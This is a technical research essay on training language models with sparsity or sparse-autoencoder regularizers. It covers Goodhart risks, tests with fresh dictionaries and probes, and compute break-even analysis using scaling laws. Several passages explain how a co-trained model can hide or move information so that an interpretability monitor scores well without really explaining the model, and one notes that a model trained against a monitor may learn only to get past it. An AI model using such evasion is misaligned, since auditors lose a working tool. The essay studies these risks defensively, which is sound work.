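Suppose two features, "this is a recipe" and "this is a quantity", have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. Of every 100 tokens with at least one of them, 80 have both, 10 have only the recipe feature and 10 have only the quantity feature. Two separate latents reconstruct every token exactly, with an average of 1.8 active. A single merged latent along the diagonal lowers that average to 1. It reconstructs the 80 tokens with both features exactly, but turns a recipe-only token (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5.

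With a frozen model, that error counts against the merged latent. In co-training, the model can remove the error because the gradient pushes the activation (1, 0) towards (0.5, 0.5). Recipe-only and quantity-only tokens then have identical activations, the error is zero, and L0 falls from 1.8 to 1. Only the prediction loss opposes this, and only to the extent that telling the two kinds of token apart improves prediction on 20 tokens in 100. A new SAE trained on this model will find the same merged latent and score just as well.

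The model can preserve the distinction by writing (0.6, 0.4) for a recipe and (0.4, 0.6) for a quantity. The merged latent still reconstructs both as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of only 0.02 each. A later layer can subtract the two coordinates and multiply by five to recover the original signal. The information has moved into a direction that barely affects the SAE loss.

Something similar seems to have happened in the SoLU models, although their training involved no SAE. SoLU shrinks activations that are spread over many neurons, and the LayerNorm after it enlarges them again. One of the SoLU researchers tested the effect on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand text examples by whether they fitted that description. After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to left or right. The check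 wasn't blinded and covered one neuron, but Elhage and colleagues warn that someone looking only at the activations before the LayerNorm could wrongly believe they understood all the features.

Information can also move to a layer without an SAE. Suppose block 2 computes whether the text is inside a quotation, and block 5 uses the result. If a tenth of tokens are inside quotations, this feature adds 0.1 to the L0 of an SAE after block 3. The model could compute it in block 4 instead, which would lower that L0 without making the model simpler. Lai and Heimersheim largely prevent this by putting an SAE at every position in the residual stream, but their SAEs don't cover the attention patterns and feed-forward neurons inside the blocks.

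The model can also shrink its residual stream, which lowers both of the published SAE terms without changing the predictions, as described earlier.

Finally, the model can drop rare features. Suppose a feature appears on one token in 10,000 and lowers the prediction loss there by 0.2. The SAE has no latent for it, so each appearance adds 0.3 to the weighted reconstruction error. Training will remove the feature, because doing so reduces the reconstruction error by 0.3 and raises the prediction loss by only 0.2 on the same tokens. The average prediction loss rises by 0.00002, which is too little to notice. The feature's rarity matters only indirectly, because a dictionary of limited width is most likely to lack latents for rare features. A thousand such losses would add up to 0.02, about half of the increase that Cetin and colleagues accepted for their activation penalty. A newly trained dictionary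 would then score better because it has less to reconstruct.

### Why the risk may be manageable

Lai and Heimersheim discarded their co-trained SAEs, along with anything those SAEs had learned about the particular model. Newly trained SAEs still performed better on the regularized models than on the plain ones. The regularized models also predicted slightly better, so they can't have lost much that was useful for the task. Lai and Heimersheim saw no sign that latents had merged.

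Braun and colleagues faced the Goodhart objection when they trained SAEs directly on a model's output. They replied that a good explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it is right to optimize for that. This is a good answer for their method because they froze the model, so a dictionary that scores better explains more of the same network. In co-training the model changes too, and the score can improve because there is less to explain. Even with a frozen model, Braun and colleagues also checked their SAEs with automated interpretability scores, which they had not optimized.

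*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post, defends this kind of work more broadly. It argues that all training optimizes some proxy for what the developers want, and that there is no fundamental reason to accept proxies based on behaviour but reject those based on internals. The main worry it discusses is that a model trained against a monitor may only learn to get past it, leaving auditors without a working tool. One reply says the important thing is to have a detector that training never used. That seems right, so tests of a co-trained model should rely on tools as different as possible from the SAEs in the loss.

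Lai and Heimersheim's evidence on this point is weaker than their results suggest. They acknowledge that they assume better SAE results mean better interpretability, and that this isn't necessarily true. Their impression that latents hadn't merged comes from a very small model, and they report neither a count of latents nor a blinded comparison.

A fresh SAE of the same kind also makes the same systematic mistakes. The best-documented one is feature absorption, as when a dog latent stays off on poodle tokens. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When feature 1 fired only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. They prove that absorption lowers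 the SAE loss, so retraining with a new seed doesn't help. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

Co-training could make absorption worse. Suppose the poodle feature always has a strength of 1 on poodle tokens, but the dog feature varies between 0.6 and 1.4, depending on how much the passage is about dogs. A latent that combines the two in equal parts leaves a squared error of 0.08 when the dog feature is at 0.6 or 1.4, and less in between. This error is a small reason to keep separate latents. The co-trained model can remove it by always writing the dog feature at 1, and a fresh SAE can then absorb the dog feature with no reconstruction error.

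### Tests from weakest to strongest

The minimum test is to fit new SAEs to the frozen regularized model, using the same settings and a new random seed. If they do no better than SAEs fit to the plain model, the gain depended on the SAEs trained with the regularized model. If they do better, the model's weights have changed in a way that suits this kind of SAE.

The new SAEs won't contain the same latents as the co-trained one, even if nothing is wrong. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted pairs of SAEs to the same activations and counted shared latents by the rule described earlier, which requires a close match in both encoder and decoder. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of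 the others. The overlap between the co-trained SAE and a fresh one is therefore informative only when compared with the overlap between two fresh ones. If fresh SAEs share 42% of their latents with each other but only 15% with the co-trained SAE, the co-trained SAE has probably specialized.

SAEs trained with different seeds differ mostly in latents that contribute little to reconstruction and prediction. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, under a looser matching rule that compared only decoder directions. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Removing unstable latents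 damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. The unstable latents also spanned much the same subspace in every SAE, so when one SAE lacks a latent found in another, it has often just divided that subspace differently. An experimenter could therefore train a few SAEs on each model and compare only the stable latents.

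Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do. Some of that agreement may come from the shared loss rather than the model, so agreement between seeds can be misleading.

**A new width and sparsity.** If the gain appears only in SAEs with a width and L0 close to those used in co-training, the model has adapted to that setting. Both matter because an SAE that has too few latents, or can activate too few at once, blends features that occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for an L0 below the true number of active features, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows it for dictionaries that are too narrow.

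Suppose feature 1 appears alone on 6% of tokens and with feature 2 on another 2%, always at strength 1, and a single latent has to reconstruct both kinds of token. If the latent tilts by an angle θ from feature 1 towards feature 2, the squared error is sin²θ on tokens with feature 1 alone and 1 − sin 2θ on tokens with both. The average error is smallest when tan 2θ = 2 × 2/6, a tilt of about 17 degrees. The best tilt is zero only if the features never occur together. A regularized model could score well at a low L0 simply because its latents blend features more, and a sweep would show that gain shrinking as L0 rises. A gain that holds across the sweep rules this out, but not absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found at every size and sparsity they tried.

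If the model trained with L1 SAEs, the experimenter can fit TopK, Gated or JumpReLU SAEs to its activations. An L1 SAE underestimates the strength of every feature, so a model can look easier to decompose by arranging its activations to limit the harm from this shrinkage. A TopK SAE doesn't shrink features, so that part of the gain would disappear. Any gain that remains with the other SAEs doesn't depend on the details of the L1 loss. But all these SAEs represent an activation as a sparse sum of directions, and optimizing for sparsity encourages absorption in all of them.

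Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Training can therefore produce cleaner SAE features without making the feed-forward computation any simpler. If SAE scores improve but transcoder scores don't, the vectors passed between the model's blocks have become easier to decompose, but the computation hasn't. If both improve, at least some of the computation has become easier to decompose too.

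A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, so it doesn't depend on a dictionary. Chanin and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-2-2B to detect a token's first letter, and compared them with the SAE latent that best matched each letter. No SAE performed as well as the probes. One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 is perfect), but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. When the researchers removed the part of this second latent's direction that lay along the S probe, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's answer, so the latent had been carrying the first-letter information.

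Running the same test on a plain and a regularized model can separate several explanations. If the probe gets worse on the regularized model's raw activations, the model has lost the concept or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. If the probe is as good as before but the best latent misses more cases, the dictionary has merged or absorbed the concept. If neither gets worse, the regularizer has passed the test for that concept. The first-letter task would make no sense in the Shakespeare model, where every token is a single character, but a probe could be trained to detect whether the text is inside the name of someone in the play.

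Measures that use only the dictionary can miss a complete merger. *MetaSAEs* uses the φ coefficient, the correlation between two latents' on-off patterns, to detect blended latents, and treats a lower average φ as better. Suppose 0.8% of all tokens in the recipe example have both features, 0.1% have only the first, and another 0.1% have only the second. Two separate latents for these features then have a φ of 0.89. If they merge into one, the pair disappears and the average falls. *MetaSAEs* acknowledges that splitting a latent can raise or lower co-occurrence, and argues that slight blending is the more common problem in large dictionaries.

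The experimenter can leave some layers out of the SAE loss and fit dictionaries to those as well. If they are harder to decompose than the same layers of a model trained without that loss, the difficulty has moved there. If they are at least as easy to decompose, the gain extends beyond the layers that training targeted. When every position in the residual stream has an SAE, the experimenter can run the same test on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers.

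**Judging individual latents.** This is the only test here that directly examines what the latents mean, but it is easy to do badly. The SoLU study used a good procedure. Its evaluators, who did not know which model a neuron came from, saw about 20 passages on which it fired strongly and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. They judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes. With samples of 60, the standard error of a difference is about 9 percentage points, so the typical gain of 25 points is convincing, but the gain in the largest model, from 33% to 42%, could be noise. The study also tested a model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, which scored about halfway between the other two, so part of the gain may not come from SoLU.

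Elhage and colleagues have since become more pessimistic about this measure. Researchers can learn little from strong activations about what a neuron does when it fires weakly, especially once they optimize for clean strong activations. Evaluators should therefore see examples from the whole range of activations. To detect merged latents, they also need examples in which only one of two related concepts is present. Otherwise the merged latent in the recipe example would pass, because most of its strongest examples would be recipes with quantities.

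Automated judging has the same weakness, and its reliability is disputed, so *AbsTopK* (2025) leaves it out of its SAE evaluation. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its closest match in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10. A high score shows that someone can describe when a latent fires, but not that training another SAE would produce the same latent.

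The table shows which of these tests researchers have published for co-training and for adapter fine-tuning.

| Test | Co-training | Adapter fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | Passed on most layers, with ten pairs of models | Not run |
| New width and sparsity | Several levels of sparsity, no results by width | Not run with fresh SAEs |
| Another type of dictionary | Not run | Not run |
| Transcoder | Not run | Not run |
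| Probes | Not run | Sparse probing rose by less than the test's noise |
| Layers without the regularizer | Not run | Later activations slightly closer to the original model's |
| Judging latents | Informal impression only | Automated scores unchanged |

### How the risk differs between methods

| Method | What training optimizes | Scores this weakens |
|---|---|---|
| L1 activation penalty | Size of neuron activations | Number of active neurons |
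| Adapter fine-tuning | Predictions with one frozen SAE inserted | Cross-entropy increase with that SAE |
| Co-training | Errors and sparsity of SAEs that change with the model | Every score from the co-trained SAEs, and partly those from fresh SAEs of the same kind |

An activation penalty contains no part of the decomposition tool, so training does not optimize the score of a dictionary fitted afterwards. The dictionary can still be misleading, for example because the model has a lower effective dimension or predicts worse. Training does optimize the sparsity of the neurons, so a low number of active neurons is weak evidence that the neurons have become easier to understand.

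Adapter fine-tuning puts a frozen SAE into the forward pass but leaves out its reconstruction and sparsity losses. When all the adapters come after the SAE, its latents can't change, so co-adaptation can affect only how later layers use its output, which is a narrower risk than in co-training. However, the main result in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* is a smaller increase in cross-entropy with the SAE used to train the adapters, which is close to what they were trained to reduce. The main result for co-training is less vulnerable to adaptation to a particular SAE because it comes from SAEs that played no part in training. A useful extra test for adapters would be to swap in an SAE from another seed without retraining them. If the improvement survives, the adapters have corrected errors that both SAEs make, and if it vanishes, they have adapted to one dictionary.

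Co-training carries the most risk because the SAE and the model both change to lower the same loss. The experimenter can control how strongly the model adapts to the SAEs by scaling their gradient into the model by β, as described earlier, with β = 0 as the stop-gradient run. Fitting fresh SAEs and probes at several values of β would show where problems start. If the SAE scores keep improving as β rises while the probe scores level off or get worse, the extra improvement probably comes from co-adaptation, and the β at which this starts is a sensible upper limit.

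## What the regularizer costs and when it is worth paying

A regularizer may pass these tests, with fresh dictionaries and probes both doing well on the regularized model, and still not be worth using. The model may predict worse, or it may take extra compute to train that could have gone into a better dictionary for an ordinary model. Comparing these options requires a common unit, and compute is the most convenient one.

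### Five kinds of cost

Researchers most often report the rise in prediction loss, but a small rise can accompany a large drop in benchmark scores. When Lomeli and colleagues made Qwen3-1.7B about 90% sparse, its loss rose 1.7%, from 1.843 at the starting checkpoint to 1.875, while its score on the programming test mentioned earlier was 18% lower than the control's.

Third, regularization can add compute and memory during training, by amounts that vary widely between methods. An activation penalty adds almost nothing, since the model computes its activations anyway. With the special GPU code that Cetin and colleagues wrote, the sparse models trained 1.5% slower at 0.5 billion parameters, but 11.6% faster at 1.5 billion and 21.9% faster at 2 billion. At 1.5 billion parameters, peak memory also fell by 28%.

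Sparsifying a finished model takes extra training before it predicts as well as it did at the start. Lomeli and colleagues gave models already trained on 80 tokens per parameter a new activation function and a 90% sparsity target. The models needed another 30 to 55 tokens per parameter, or 38% to 69% of the original training, to return to their old loss. An ordinary model would have kept improving during that extra training.

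The fourth drawback is the compute needed to tune the penalty strength. Repeating Cetin's search over eight strengths with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 10 billion tokens, instead of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30 billion tokens, would take about a ninth of the compute per run. All eight runs together would use less compute than one full-size run, though the best strength may not carry over exactly to full size.

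The last drawback is that researchers who regularize a model can't reuse existing work on the standard version. Published dictionaries such as Gemma Scope, and the labels and circuits that other groups have found, apply only to the models they were made for. Nobody can quantify this drawback, but it may be the largest one for a small research group.

### From loss to compute

A scaling law relates a model's loss to its training compute, so it can turn a rise in loss into an amount of extra training. The simplest one comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls as roughly the 0.05 power of compute:

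L ∝ C^(−0.05)

If a regularizer multiplies the loss by 1 + r, recovering the original loss takes (1 + r)^20 times the compute. Offsetting a 1% increase in loss therefore takes about 22% more compute.

Lomeli and colleagues report a 0.93% rise in loss, from 2.145 to 2.165, in a model with 0.81 billion parameters and 89% of its gate values at zero. By Kaplan's law, offsetting that rise takes about 20% more compute (1.0093^20 ≈ 1.20). Part of the rise came from switching to a type of gate that takes less compute, which raised the loss to 2.150 before the model was made sparse.

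The Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, has a different form. With N parameters and D training tokens,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

No amount of training reduces the constant term, 1.69. For the 0.81-billion model, with about 1.05 billion weights including embeddings and 190 billion tokens, the other two terms are 0.35 and 0.29. The total of 2.32 doesn't match the measured 2.145 because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to different data, but only the change in loss matters here. Lowering the total by 0.020 requires about 10.8% more parameters and 10.8% more tokens, which is 23% more compute.

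The two laws nearly agree on this model but not on a larger one. In the model with 5.79 billion parameters, the same recipe raised the loss by 0.65%.

| Model | Loss, plain → sparse | Extra compute by Kaplan's law | Extra compute by the Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 billion parameters | 2.145 → 2.165 | 20% | 23% |
| 5.79 billion parameters | 1.781 → 1.792 | 13% | 22% |

Under Kaplan's law, the extra compute needed to offset a rise in loss depends only on the percentage rise. Under the Chinchilla law, it depends on the rise relative to the loss that training can still remove, which shrinks as models improve. Offsetting a rise of 0.020 in the larger model would take 25% more compute under the first law and 45% more under the second. Someone training a strong model should therefore use a law that includes a floor on the loss, or at least report both figures.

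Lomeli's own models offer a check. Between the 0.81-billion and 5.79-billion models, training compute grew 35-fold and the plain models' loss fell from 2.145 to 1.781, which gives an exponent of 0.052. With that exponent, offsetting the 0.93% rise in loss would take 19 to 20% more training compute.

Both calculations assume that the extra compute goes into a larger model as well as more tokens. Training the same model for longer is a worse way to recover the loss. The plain 0.81-billion model reached a loss of 2.169 after 5.5 units of training and 2.162 after 6, so it needed a little under 6 units to match the sparse model's loss after 9. By this measure, the sparse model used at least 50% more training. The estimate is rough, because four plain models of this size that differed only in random seed had losses with a standard deviation of 0.002.

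Offsetting even a small rise in loss can therefore take much more compute. Cetin and colleagues call a loss within 2% of the baseline negligible, but offsetting the 1.9% rise from their recommended penalty would take about 45% more compute by either scaling law. The 11.6% gain in training speed makes up for only part of that. By Kaplan's law, offsetting the effect of the hard limit on the hidden state in Takahashi and colleagues' TopK language models would take between six and seven times the compute, though estimates from a small exponent are unreliable over so large a gap.

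### What co-training adds

Co-training may also raise the loss, and it has to run every training token through the SAEs, which adds overhead that depends on their width. The table gives this overhead for the four-block model in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* and for a 23-block model with 1.26 billion parameters from Lomeli's series. Both figures are calculated for SAEs with 16 latents per dimension of the residual stream, placed at the same positions as in that post.

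| | Four-block model | 1.26-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 64 | 2,304 |
| Latents per SAE | 1,024 | 36,864 |
| Number of SAEs | 5 | 24 |
| Weights in the model | 216,000 | 1.26 billion |
| Weights in all the SAEs | 661,000 | 4.08 billion |
| Extra weights | 306% | 324% |
| Extra operations, ordinary code | 306% | 324% |
| Extra operations, TopK with sparse code | 51% | 54% |

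In ordinary code, each weight takes about one multiplication per token in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so an SAE's share of the operations equals its share of the weights. A TopK SAE's encoder must still compute every latent to find the largest K, but the decoder and the whole backward pass can use only those K latents. That leaves about one multiplication per encoder weight, a sixth of the original work.

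This count slightly overstates the relative overhead of co-training because it leaves out the attention scores and next-token probabilities that a transformer also computes. Lomeli and colleagues give 3.1 × 10²¹ operations for training the 1.26-billion model, 1.6 times the count from its weights alone. Co-training adds 200% to that total with ordinary code and 33% with sparse code.

Sparse code doesn't reduce the memory for the SAE weights. Training with the usual optimizer requires storing three numbers per weight, the weight itself and two running averages. At four bytes per number, the SAEs take 49 GB and the model 15 GB. Together they fit on one large GPU, with little room for anything else.

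The percentages stay constant across model sizes only if the dictionary grows in proportion to the residual stream, and larger models probably need dictionaries that grow faster. With 131,072 latents per SAE, the SAEs for the 1.26-billion-parameter model would have 11.5 times as many weights as the model. Attaching the SAEs only for the last tenth of training would cut the overhead in operations to a tenth, but nobody has tested whether that leaves the model enough time to change.

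By Kaplan's law, using the compute in the table's last two rows to train a larger plain model instead would lower its loss by 2% to 7%. Someone who mainly wants a capable model gives up that improvement by co-training, even if the SAE losses don't harm prediction.

### The same compute spent on a dictionary

Fitting dictionaries after training takes far less compute than regularizing during pretraining, because a dictionary needs only a few billion tokens and pretraining uses hundreds of billions. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) needed between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens to train SAEs of 2,048 to 65,536 latents to convergence. Fitting all 24 SAEs in the table to the finished 1.26-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens would take under 4% of the model's pretraining compute, even with ordinary code.

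The question is then how much a larger dictionary helps. Gao and colleagues fitted a law for the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4, relative to always guessing the mean activation. With 32 active latents and n latents in total, it comes to about

error = 0.20 + 1.49 · n^(−0.163)

The error is 0.47 with 32,768 latents, 0.45 with 65,536 and 0.42 with 131,072. Each doubling removes about 6% of the error, but a floor of 0.20 remains however wide the dictionary is. One suggested explanation for this floor is unstructured noise in the activations.

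Doubling the width n also takes about 2^1.65 ≈ 3.1 times the compute, because the number of tokens to convergence grew as n^0.65 on GPT-4 and the work per token grows in proportion to n. Reducing the error by 30% from the 32,768-latent level would take roughly 90 times as many latents and 1,600 times the compute, if the scaling law holds that far.

Gao and colleagues also measured the lowest error achievable with a given compute budget, as Anthropic (2024) had already done for dictionaries. The error was 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084), where C is the budget as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Raising the budget from a ten-millionth to a hundred-thousandth lowers the error from 0.31 to 0.24. A regularizer that wastes 20% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would use 20,000 times as much compute as the larger of these budgets.

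These results are hard to compare with the gains from regularization because the studies use different measures. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning the model with adapters, or the SAE with a KL term, removed 20% to 55% of the cross-entropy increase and took little compute. Gao and colleagues found that the cross-entropy increase follows a power law in reconstruction error at fixed L0, so widening the dictionary should also reduce the cross-entropy increase, but slowly. Fine-tuning is clearly the better method to try first if the goal is to make the decomposed model predict better.

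Widening the dictionary, however, can improve the latents themselves, which fine-tuning mostly doesn't do. Larger dictionaries generally did better in Gao and colleagues' tests of whether latents matched known concepts, had simple explanations and affected few outputs. There is not yet comparable evidence for any regularizer in a language model of any size. Better reconstruction alone would be a poor reason to widen, because an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent each and explain nothing, as Gao and colleagues point out.

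Regularization could be more worthwhile in larger models. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and that the error fell more slowly as latents were added. If a regularizer kept its gain in such models, matching that gain with a larger dictionary would take more and more latents. This is speculation until someone co-trains a large model.

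### The break-even point

Gao and colleagues also measure a dictionary's quality by how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. When they inserted their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, a measure that makes the SAE look much better than the compute comparison does.

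This puts the regularizer's cost and its benefit on one scale. Suppose a dictionary raises the plain model's loss by g, and a regularizer raises the model's own loss by r but removes a fraction c of the gap. The decomposed model then predicts better only if

c · g > r

With r = 0.020 and g = 0.15, the regularizer has to remove more than 13% of the gap. If g is only 0.05, it has to remove more than 40%.

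Decomposing GPT-4 gives the loss of a model trained with 10% of its compute, which is about 12% higher than GPT-4's under Kaplan's law. If a regularizer raised the model's own loss by 0.93%, it would have to remove about 8% of that gap to keep the decomposed model's loss the same. If it removed 30%, the decomposed model would match one trained with about 16% of GPT-4's compute. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has trained such a model and the law's exponent may not be right at that scale.

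The gap is larger when researchers replace several layers at once, so a regularizer's benefits outweigh its drawbacks more easily for someone tracing circuits through a whole model than for someone studying one layer.

### The methods side by side

Most of the methods have never faced the break-even test, because nobody measured what they do to a dictionary.

| Method | Largest model tested | Gain in dictionary quality | Capability cost | Fresh dictionary? |
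|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 activation penalty | 5.8 billion parameters | Not measured | Loss up 0.65% to 1.9% | None fitted |
| Decorrelation loss | Llama with 8 billion | Not measured | Perplexity up about 1.5 in a small model | No results |
| Co-training with SAEs | Four blocks, 216,000 parameters | Smaller cross-entropy increase on most layers | None seen | Yes |
| Adapters around a frozen SAE | Gemma with 27 billion | Cross-entropy increase down 30–55% | Mostly none, 1.2 points on MMLU at 9 billion | No, same SAE |
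| Sparse attention by fine-tuning | OLMo with 7 billion | Not measured; simpler links between latents | Loss up 1.8% | Yes, on GPT-2 |
| Distance cost with swaps | Two-layer transformer | Not measured | Loss up to 11 times higher on simple tasks | None fitted |
| Fixed groups | Gemma with 1 billion | Not measured | Worse performance in Gemma | None fitted |
| TopoLoss | Small vision transformer | L0 down 11% in an SAE that was not sparse | 1.6 points of accuracy | Yes |

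In the table, co-training is the only method that clearly improved freshly trained dictionaries in a language model, and that model is thousands of times smaller than those in most of the other rows. Papers on the methods that scale either don't measure the dictionary or report a better score for the same SAE used in training.

### Choosing a method

1. **Decide whether the model can change.** Someone who wants to understand a model already in use should leave it alone and put the compute into the dictionary, first with a KL term at the end of training and then with more latents. If the weights can change but there's no budget for pretraining, adapters suit work with many SAEs at once. Pretraining methods make sense mainly for people who were going to train a model anyway.

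2. **Decide what to decompose.** For feed-forward layers, an L1 penalty with a ReLU gate is the natural candidate, and the layer's own neurons may then serve as the dictionary. For the residual stream, co-training has the only direct evidence. For connections between tokens, sparse attention is the best tested. The locality losses aren't ready for a language model whose performance matters.

3. **Set the largest tolerable cost before the first run.** State it as compute, and include the overhead. A budget of 20% allows a loss rise of about 0.9% with an activation penalty. Co-training the 1.26-billion model exceeds that budget before its loss rises at all, even with sparse code. Where the architecture is negotiable, a wider feed-forward layer can offset some of the loss from sparsity, as Korznikov and colleagues found in their small models.

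4. **Measure the gap on a plain model.** Fit the best affordable dictionary, including the KL fine-tuning, and record g at the L0 that the work needs. Then calculate the fraction that a regularizer would have to remove to break even. If that fraction is above a half, no published result suggests that a regularizer will manage it, and the experiment can end there.

5. **Run a small pilot.** For an activation penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter setup suggested earlier is a reasonable size. Train one plain ReLU model and three with different penalty strengths, fit fresh dictionaries to all four, and pick the strength with the best trade-off. Then train two more seeds of that model and of the plain one. These eight runs take about nine tenths of the compute of one 1.5-billion model on 30 billion tokens. For co-training, fine-tuning GPT-2 small is the obvious pilot.

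6. **Stop when the gain fails a fair comparison.** The fresh-dictionary gain has to exceed the break-even fraction, survive against a plain model with the same loss, and beat a dictionary on the plain model that had the same extra compute. A drop in probe accuracy on the regularized model's raw activations is also a reason to stop, whatever the dictionary scores. If the gain passes, repeat the comparison at about three times the size before paying for the full run, and give up if the gain has shrunk by more than the noise between seeds can explain.
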